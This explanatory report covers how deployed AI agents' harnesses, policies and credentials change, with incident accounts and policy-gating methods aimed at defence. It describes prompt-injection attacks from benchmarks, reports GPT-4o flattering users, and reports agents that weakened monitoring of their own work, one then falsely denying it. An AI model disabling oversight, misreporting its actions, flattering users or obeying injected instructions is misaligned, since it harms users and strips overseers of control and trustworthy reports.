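# Controlling changes to a deployed AI agent's policies, keys and capabilities

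## What counts as changing a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions through software tools. It might search a database, send an email or make a payment, then read the result and choose its next step. Businesses give deployed agents authority over money, records and other people's accounts, but the agents rarely stay as they were first released. Owners rewrite their instructions and connect new tools, developers release new versions of the language model, keys expire, and some agents keep notes that shape their later behaviour. After any of these changes, an agent can be rather different from the one that was originally given its permissions, and still hold those permissions without anyone having examined it again.

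Methods for controlling such changes come from two older fields. Software engineers have long tested new versions before release, tried them on a few users first and gone back to the old version when something broke. Security engineers work with keys, permissions and signed evidence of what a machine is running. Neither practice fits agents neatly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the conventional service account, which runs a stable program against a fixed set of resources. An agent chooses its tools as it works, and the content it reads can influence what it does next.

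### The model and its harness

Engineers use the word harness for everything around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and the program that runs them. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a post on the blog of the software company LangChain, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent more exactly as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h is a set of three procedures that select what the model sees, carry out its actions, and end the run. Under this definition, replacing h produces a different agent even if m stays the same.

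Changing an agent's harness can greatly change its performance. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models inside four harnesses on three collections of computer tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and 19 in one called PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Some of the causes were mundane. PI's command shell has no default time limit, so 34 runs across all models and two of the collections hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, which ended 55 runs, most of them by one model that kept sending the same incomplete edit. Each score comes from one run per task, so a gap of two or three tasks means little, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of seventeen.

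Changing the harness can also change how safe an agent is. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 test cases in which an agent doing an ordinary job encounters a malicious instruction in a file, message or web page. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 12.6% of runs inside the harness Nanobot, 23.8% inside Hermes and 54.7% inside OpenClaw. It finished the ordinary job in 93% to 97% of runs in all three, so an owner who looked only at completed work would have noticed almost nothing wrong. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than MiniMax M3 inside Nanobot but worse inside Hermes. All the services were simulated and another language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gaps between them.

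Better models may not solve this problem. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that the choice of harness matters more for the safety of stronger models than of weaker ones. Changes short of replacing the harness can also affect an agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a period of worse answers from its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model, including an added instruction to keep replies short.

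### Capabilities, policies and credentials

An online shop runs a refund agent that may read orders, email customers and refund up to $100 at a time and $2,000 a day. The shop can change the agent's policies, its keys or its capabilities, each without changing the other two.

A capability is something the agent can do through a tool. The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* defines a refund tool much like the shop's, with a name, a one-line description for the model to read, and a single input for the amount in whole dollars. The definition doesn't limit the amount.

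The refund limit is part of the agent's policy, a set of rules enforced outside the model that determine which actions the agent may take. In the tutorial, one rule permits a call to the refund tool when the amount is below $1,000, so a request for $500 succeeds and a request for $2,000 fails. A gateway between the agent and the tool applies the rule to every call, so nothing written in a customer's email can override it. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action takes precedence over one that permits it.

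Writing such rules takes care. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be $500 or less, but its rule permits only amounts under $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. A limit on the shop's daily total is harder to enforce because the policy engine evaluates each call by itself, using only the request and the facts that arrive with it. Unless something supplies the day's running total, twenty-one refunds of $100 will all pass.

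A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets the agent prove its identity to another system, such as the token that the shop's payment service requires before it pays out. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a fixed key or a plain bearer token works for anyone who gets hold of it. Taking the refund tool away from the agent does not cancel the token, so anyone with a copy can go on using it.

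### Who, what may it do, and what is it running

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular action.

Neither check shows what software and configuration the agent is running. If someone rewrites the refund agent's instructions, it will still present the same token and have the same permissions. Attestation provides signed evidence of what is running, which another party checks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides this work among three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party, here perhaps the payment service, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester.

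Attestation uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any size. With the hash functions that NIST has standardised, any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a piece of data, and that others can check with a matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody altered it afterwards.

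An operator can list the agent's components and their versions in a manifest, then hash the manifest and sign the hash. Anyone can later hash the running configuration, and a different value means that something on the list has changed. The comparison does not show whether the change matters, and it misses changes to anything not on the list.

### Six classes of change

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls a change to an agent or its situation a mutation, and classifies mutations by why an earlier permission may no longer be suitable. The examples below apply these classes to the refund agent.

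| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The model, instructions, memory, reusable skills or the harness program | The shop moves the agent to a new model version |
| Capability | Tools, outside services, network access or credentials | The agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses |
| Delegation | Sub-agents and what they inherit | The agent passes fraud checks to a second agent, which works with the same payment token |
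| Task phase | The stage of the work, and so the consequences of the next action | The agent goes from drafting a refund to paying it |
| Trust context | Outside content that begins to steer later behaviour | A sentence from a customer's email ends up in memory as a standing rule |
| Enforcement | Approval rules, isolation, logging, checks or the means of rollback | Somebody turns off the log of refunds |

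The classes overlap. For example, the customer's sentence in memory changes both the trust context and the control state. The classes also include more than people usually mean by "change", because an agent can move to a new task phase while its model, harness and list of tools stay exactly the same. The manifest is the same whether the agent is drafting a refund or paying it, yet only the payment costs the shop money. A matching manifest also doesn't prove that the tools are the same, since an unchanged wrapper on the shop's side may now call a different program on someone else's server.

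Not every change on the list needs a fresh approval, and stopping an agent each time it stores a new memory would be impractical. Zhang and Zhang offer the classes as a checklist of what to re-examine, then propose rules for how much authority an agent keeps after a change. Their work is formal, and they have not measured how often any class of change occurs in deployed agents or how often it causes harm.

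### Where changes come from

The operator, the organisation that configures and runs the agent, makes the most visible changes. It chooses the model and tools, sets the policy and hands out credentials. It can examine these changes before they take effect, which is much harder with changes that come from elsewhere.

Suppliers can change an agent without its operator's involvement. A model developer may replace one version with another, and a harness maker may ship an update. Tools often come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside services. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They describe how a tool server can widen an agent's range of action by changing the descriptions that the model reads, without any release by the operator. They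 propose requiring new approval, or narrower permissions, whenever a tool appears or its definition changes.

Even a careful operator can miss a model substitution. Li and colleagues restricted each model in their experiment to its developer's own service and turned off fallbacks to other providers. On four tasks with images, DeepSeek's service still passed the image inputs to another DeepSeek model, which is its standard practice.

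Agents also change themselves. Many keep a memory between tasks, and some write reusable skills or revise their own workflows. An agent that can learn a shop's customs is more useful than one that starts afresh with each task, but the same ability can turn a passing remark into a lasting instruction. In the attacks that Bai and colleagues staged, malicious content left a lasting trace, such as a memory entry or an altered setting, in 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Ordinary use would presumably leave fewer such traces. The harnesses did worst when the agent's job was to set up connectors, credentials or policies, because the attacker could include a weaker setting in work the owner had requested.

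An outsider causes this kind of self-made change, although the agent writes it. The operator can check its own modifications before release, a supplier's changes at the point of connection, and the agent's changes by controlling what the agent may store.

### A request to change the refund agent

The shop's owners now want to raise the refund limit from $100 to $250 and add the tool that changes delivery addresses. These are different kinds of change. Zhang and Zhang separate an agent's competence (what it can work out) from its affordances (the actions its harness lets it express) and its authority (the effects the surrounding system will permit). The higher limit adds only authority, because the refund tool could always accept a larger number but the policy blocked it. In their scheme, this is a new permission from the owners and falls outside the six classes, which concern old permissions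 going stale. The address tool adds an affordance, but under a policy that denies actions by default, it does nothing until the owners also write a rule to permit it.

The risks differ too. The daily total is still $2,000, so the shop can't lose more to bad refunds in a day than before, but eight refunds can now reach that limit instead of twenty. No dollar limit covers the address tool. One wrong address change can cost the shop the full value of a parcel, and an agent that already reads orders can find the expensive parcels. Reviewers who looked at each capability separately would probably miss that combined risk.

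Official guidance for such cases is still at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether authorization can adjust when an agent gains new tools, and how its keys should be issued, updated and revoked. A controlled change to the refund agent would follow this outline.

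1. The owners propose the modification in writing, with a reason for each part and the name of the person who answers for it.
2. A reviewer compares the new manifest with the last approved one and accounts for every difference, including any that nobody proposed.
3. The owners test the new version on past cases and then in shadow mode, in which it receives real requests but its decisions take no effect.
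4. Someone with no stake in a quick release approves or rejects the version at a gate, a check that a modification must pass before it takes effect.
5. The system that runs the new version re-attests, producing fresh signed evidence that a verifier checks against the approved manifest.
6. The operator issues keys to the new version and revokes the old ones, which means cancelling them before they would have expired.
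7. Staff watch the agent while it serves a small share of customers, and widen its use only if refunds and address changes look right.
8. If they do not, the owners undo the change with a rollback to the earlier version, though money already refunded and parcels already redirected will not come back with it.

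## What has gone wrong when changes were weakly controlled?

Since the start of 2025, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each undone changes to a widely used AI product and published an account of what went wrong. xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on the social network X, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code. Only Claude Code works mostly by taking actions, while Grok and ChatGPT mainly answered questions at the time. But the incidents are still relevant to the owner of a refund agent, who also changes prompts, models and harnesses, as these companies did.

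### Grok, February to July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the standing instructions that the Grok bot on X receives before every conversation, known as its system prompt, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned, got replies about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. CNBC tried the bot and got similar replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

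xAI had a check for this kind of change. It put edits to the prompt through code review, and it admitted that the edit had circumvented that process, in a statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The fault lasted a few hours, and users found it because the replies were so plainly out of place. xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person could reach the prompt or why nobody noticed at first, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out.

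The same thing had happened three months earlier, in February 2025, when users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison reproduces a post in which Babuschkin said the employee was trying to help but hadn't asked anyone first. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them, which is presumably how they caught the edit. Any changes xAI made to its approval process after February did not prevent the edit in May.

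According to Engadget, xAI promised after the May incident to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI kept these promises only in part. On 7 July 2025 it updated some code upstream of the bot, and the update brought a set of retired instructions back into use. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and 16 hours passed before xAI took the bot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That is a long time for a company that had promised a round-the-clock watch. Tighter review of prompt edits might not have helped, because this time the change was in the code around the prompt.

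The published prompts were of little use here. xAI blamed text that included the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison could not find that line anywhere in the prompts' GitHub history. He noted that xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, and recommended that the copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI did share some later changes. Willison recorded that when Grok 4 started looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub.

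The updates then seem to have stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a US non-profit's review of nine AI companies, dates the last one to December 2025. xAI's GitHub page dates it to 18 November 2025, although in September 2026 the page also showed updates made that month to the company's coding agent and to the algorithm behind X's feed. xAI has probably changed Grok's prompts in the nine or ten months since the last update, so the published versions are probably out of date. xAI is still more open than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies, only xAI and Anthropic publish any system prompts for their deployed products, and Anthropic's omit the descriptions of the tools that the model can use.

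### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions.

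The cause was in the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, though people may reward an answer for agreeing with them. It also made changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

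Before release, OpenAI's update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems.

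The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague impressions against good test results, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured how much people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattering answers more.

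OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for this rule, so a model that broke it could still pass testing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model with goals so clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was misbehaving. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish the emergency prompt. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its prompts from before and after the rollback, and posted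 a comparison.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even minor updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

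### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic blamed three changes for its coding agent's poor performance in the spring. All three affected the harness, and each got past the company's checks in a different way.

| Change | In force | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted the loss |
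| Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, with a bug that repeated the removal at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | The tests before release covered too little |

The second change affected the model's reasoning, which Claude Code keeps in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Engineers wanted to make idle sessions cheaper to resume by clearing the older reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every turn until the session ended. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which stores text already processed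 so that repeat requests are cheaper. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, who were often using a different version from the public one. One experiment with message queues ran only inside the company, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with the related code repositories included. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after fixing the bug, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

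Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction on length. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The company did not name the evaluation or give its margin of error, so the figure is weak evidence of how much worse the agent became in ordinary use. A test can easily miss a drop this small. On the 63 command-line tasks that Li and colleagues used to compare harnesses, 3% would be about two tasks, which could be luck in a single run.

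Users began complaining in early March, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so the overall effect looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. The third arrived six days after the second ended, which left users little time to see the agent recover. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published of 6,852 of her session files. She found that the agent had gone from researching a problem before editing to editing first. Her data end on 1 April, so they can reflect only the first two changes.

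The changes also reached Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, but not the API, which developers use to call the model directly. A shop that had built its refund agent on the SDK could therefore have ended up with a worse agent without changing anything itself.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the agent less capable. According to InfoQ, one user reported that the instructions on length were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, but a single report is weak evidence.

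### Anthropic's server faults, August and September 2025

Half a year earlier, Anthropic had made similar promises in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which traced another run of complaints to three bugs in the servers that run its models. Neither the models nor the harness had changed.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. A second bug, from 25 August, put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies. The third arose during a repair, when engineers rewrote the code that picks the model's next word and removed a workaround from December 2024. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in another company's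 software, and without it the model sometimes lost its most probable next word.

These changes had also passed benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. Anthropic gave two reasons why its tests and investigations failed. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final test score can look normal. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, which made faults harder to reproduce. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. It rolled back the second and third changes between 2 and 12 September, and finished correcting the routing on the last platform on 18 September.

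Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Those measures may have improved its control over the servers, but they did not catch the harness changes of the following spring, when its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. A manifest recording an operator's model version, instructions and tools would not have revealed the server faults. It would have shown no change throughout August, even on days when some of the operator's requests were going to the wrong servers.

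### Sorting the causes

In February and May 2025, someone bypassed review to edit Grok's prompt. Better tests would not have helped, since an edit that skips review presumably skips the tests as well. A live system that refuses to load any prompt without a recorded approval might have helped, because an employee who got around the reviewers still could not have put the edit into effect.

In the cases of GPT-4o, Claude Code's caching bug and the instruction on length, people followed the process, but it included too little testing to catch the bad change. Stricter approval rules would have helped little, because the caching bug had already passed several reviews. Grok's July update may belong here too, although xAI's explanation leaves unclear what testing it received. More tests would help only if somebody thinks of the right ones. OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, yet it failed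 to test for it. Releasing a change in stages limits the damage from faults that nobody thought to test for, provided that staff measure the right thing while few people have the new version.

Overlapping changes hid each other's effects in both of Anthropic's cases. In 2025 the company had no clear way to connect complaints to particular recent changes, and the December workaround had concealed a fault for eight months. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that looked harmless individually. The usual remedy is to release changes one at a time, which is slow. A partial remedy that takes less time is to record exactly which version produced each answer, so that engineers can sort complaints by version.

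An agent may also be able to change its own controls. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and that one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). People made all the harmful changes in the other cases, and an operator can control people's changes through approvals and access rights. An agent that can edit its own monitoring needs a firmer barrier, such as settings that only a separate account can change. Because an agent may falsely deny a change, an operator also shouldn't rely on its description of what it has changed.

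One change fits none of these causes. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, but it judged that shorter waits were worth the loss and told users about the change inside the product. The gate worked, but Anthropic's judgement was wrong. Part of the GPT-4o failure was similar, since OpenAI launched despite a warning from its testers. No gate can prevent this kind of error, so the company needs to admit it and reverse the change quickly. OpenAI took about five days to do this and Anthropic took 34.

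Keys can also fail when an old credential still works after it has been replaced, as happened with the coding agent Cline and the security scanner Trivy.

### The limits of company accounts

Nearly everything known about the causes of these failures comes from the companies responsible. Outsiders could check the symptoms by querying Grok or auditing their own Claude Code sessions, but they could not inspect the release process. The companies' accounts also changed. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' warnings until a fuller account a few days later. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives at first attributed the complaints about Claude Code to deliberate changes already listed in the company's public changelog.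 The full explanation came after weeks of complaints.

Company accounts are also weak evidence about motive. Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's reasoning to save computing power as demand grew rapidly. Anthropic told Nolan that computing power was a constraint across the industry, but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never degrades its models on purpose. InfoQ noted that some readers of Anthropic's explanation thought cost was the real reason for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. Anthropic has not published how much the changes saved it, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

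The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one evaluation, while Dave Kennedy, who heads the security firm TrustedSec, claimed that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The two figures measure different things, and Nolan gives few details of Kennedy's method. She also cites tests by the security firm Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That one-point difference between models is hardly a decline, and it doesn't show the effect of changes to the harness.

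The accounts are even weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. Companies wrote them after many users had complained in public, and a fault that nobody noticed would have produced no account. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Disclosure is poor among agents generally. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading agents. Of these, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and developers or others had published known security incidents or concerns for only five.

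Bad changes are probably hardest to notice in agents that work unattended. A commenter quoted by InfoQ observed that a person using a coding agent notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while in an automated pipeline the same drop stays hidden until several tasks later. Users reported problems with Grok, ChatGPT and Claude Code because they were reading the answers, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund from an agent has little reason to report it.

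## How does a gate decide whether a new policy may take effect?

Suppose the shop's owners worry that a $250 refund limit will tempt people to open accounts just to claim refunds, so they restrict the new rule to accounts more than a year old. The gate must check whether this draft gives the agent any authority it lacks today and, if so, get a decision from someone entitled to make it. Every gateway that enforces the rules must then load exactly the text that person approved.

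### From draft to released version

An approval means little if the text can change afterwards. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026), a model for keeping track of an agent's components, therefore makes every revision of a component immutable. To correct a mistake in the refund rule, the owners would create a new revision and keep the old one as a record. A revision moves through six states in a fixed order: draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. Each move requires an explicit decision, and no revision can move backwards. If the owners deprecate the $100 rule and later want it back, they apparently have to create a new revision with the same text and approve it.

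ACM also records which components depend on which. When someone edits an agent's prompt, ACM marks the agent and its workflow as affected, and the organisation should evaluate them again before trusting them. Some types of dependency can take an affected component out of use until it is re-evaluated, while others only produce a warning. Quessadda-Vial proves that this marking always finishes and reaches the same result. There is less evidence that it helps in practice, only a set of test scenarios and a reference implementation that works with three agent frameworks. ACM leaves each organisation to set its own standard for release.

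### Does the new policy allow anything new?

The gate's central test is whether a new policy P′ allows any request that the current policy P does not. P′ grants nothing new if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of all requests that P allows. A person comparing two versions of a rule can easily get this wrong. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may discount orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but the agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule denied.

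Trying sample requests would reveal this only if somebody thought to try such an order. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes tools that consider every possible request when analyzing policies written in Cedar, the company's open-source language. They translate each policy into a mathematical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To test for new authority, the tools have the solver search for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies.

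For the refund agent, let a be the amount in dollars and d the age of the account in days.

- Old rule: a ≤ 100
- New rule: a ≤ 250 and d > 365

A newly allowed request must satisfy the new rule and break the old one, so 100 < a ≤ 250 and d > 365. The solver might return a = 200 and d = 800. A newly denied request must satisfy the old rule and break the new one. Any amount up to $100 is also below $250, so the request can break the new rule only if the account is too new (d ≤ 365). The solver might return a = 50 and d = 30.

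| Request | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to an 800-day-old account | Deny | Allow |
| $50 to a 30-day-old account | Allow | Deny |
| $50 to an 800-day-old account | Allow | Allow |
| $200 to a 30-day-old account | Deny | Deny |

Cedar Analysis reports one of four results. The two policies are equivalent if neither search finds anything, the new one is more permissive or less permissive if only one search does, and they are incomparable if both do, as here. A gate has to treat an incomparable policy as an expansion, because taking $50 refunds away from new customers doesn't make the $200 refunds safer. Otherwise, a drafter could get any new permission past the gate by adding a trivial restriction elsewhere.

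The search for newly denied requests is still useful, because the $50 example shows the owners that new customers would get no refunds. The owners probably meant the age limit to apply only to the larger refunds. A request needs only one matching permission, so the owners can keep the old rule and add the new one beside it. The combined policy still allows everything the old one did and adds only the larger refunds, so the approver has only those to consider.

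### How far to trust the answer

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer tool includes a similar check for the permissions that people and programs hold in AWS cloud accounts. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a user submits the existing policy and the updated one and receives PASS if the update allows no new access, or FAIL if it "might allow new access". The check only looks for new access, so a change like the shop's would fail, but the result wouldn't show the refunds that new customers lose.

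Whether this check acts as a gate depends on how the organisation uses it. AWS's launch announcement, *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), suggests building it into the release process, so that policies that meet the organisation's standards go ahead and others go back to their developers. For someone editing a policy by hand in the web console, however, the check is optional and AWS charges for each use, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

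A policy analysis is sound if a clean result is always right, and complete if every problem it reports is real. The engine that AWS uses for its cloud permission language is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved that five analyses of Cedar policies are both sound and complete, assuming the solver itself is correct. One of the five is the gate's test, which checks whether one set of policies allows everything that another does. It is fast enough to run on every edit. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the eight. AWS runs a version of this code in production and tests it daily against the one that Torlak verified.

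Soundness matters more than completeness for a gate. A false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to review, while a false "no new access" result would let an expansion through unreviewed. But false alarms also add to the number of approval requests, and people examine each request less carefully when there are many.

### Policies that change during a task

The shop changes its rule perhaps once a month, but the same test can also control a policy that changes every few seconds. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task, allowing only the tool calls that the task needs. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice has asked for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat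 service Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Another message contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the instruction fools the model, the model will also propose adding the tool for sending email.

Progent uses a solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. A proposal that allows no new calls takes effect at once, and any other proposal goes to an approver, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Their introductory description defines an expansion as a policy that allows everything the old one did and more, which would miss a policy that, like the shop's, adds some calls and removes others. Their algorithm is safer because it requires approval for any policy that allows even one new call.

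On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

We can learn little from these figures about the value of approval, because Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from narrow policies. On AgentDojo, a policy that the model wrote from the user's request alone and never updated cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions worked better than approving them all, and human review brought the rate down to zero. But that reviewer was careful by design, and would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or add a malicious address to the list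 of permitted recipients.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models resist such attacks better on their own, so fewer are left for Progent to stop. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The most important finding for a gate may be that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a gate that required human review only for expansions would rarely need it.

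### What the comparison cannot catch

Comparing policies does not show why an agent makes a permitted request. If a fraudster persuades the refund agent to pay $90 for a parcel that arrived safely, both the old rule and the new one allow the payment. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, including those that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. They also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes.

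Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. The refund agent may read orders and email customers, but it should not email one customer's order to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

The comparison also misses mistakes that appear in both versions of a policy. The AWS refund rule that stops just short of $500 would pass as equivalent to an unchanged copy. It doesn't check whether the facts in a request are true, either. In the discount example, AWS points out that a customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the model supplies the order quantity. If the refund agent supplies the account's age, a misleading email could get it to enter 800 days for an account opened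 yesterday, so that number should come from the shop's own records.

A policy that takes permissions away can also be harmful. Suppose a new policy removes the agent's tool for alerting the shop's fraud team. The new policy would count as less permissive, so a system built like Progent would apply it without asking anyone. The safest approach would be to require approval for removing any of a short list of permissions, such as those for raising an alarm.

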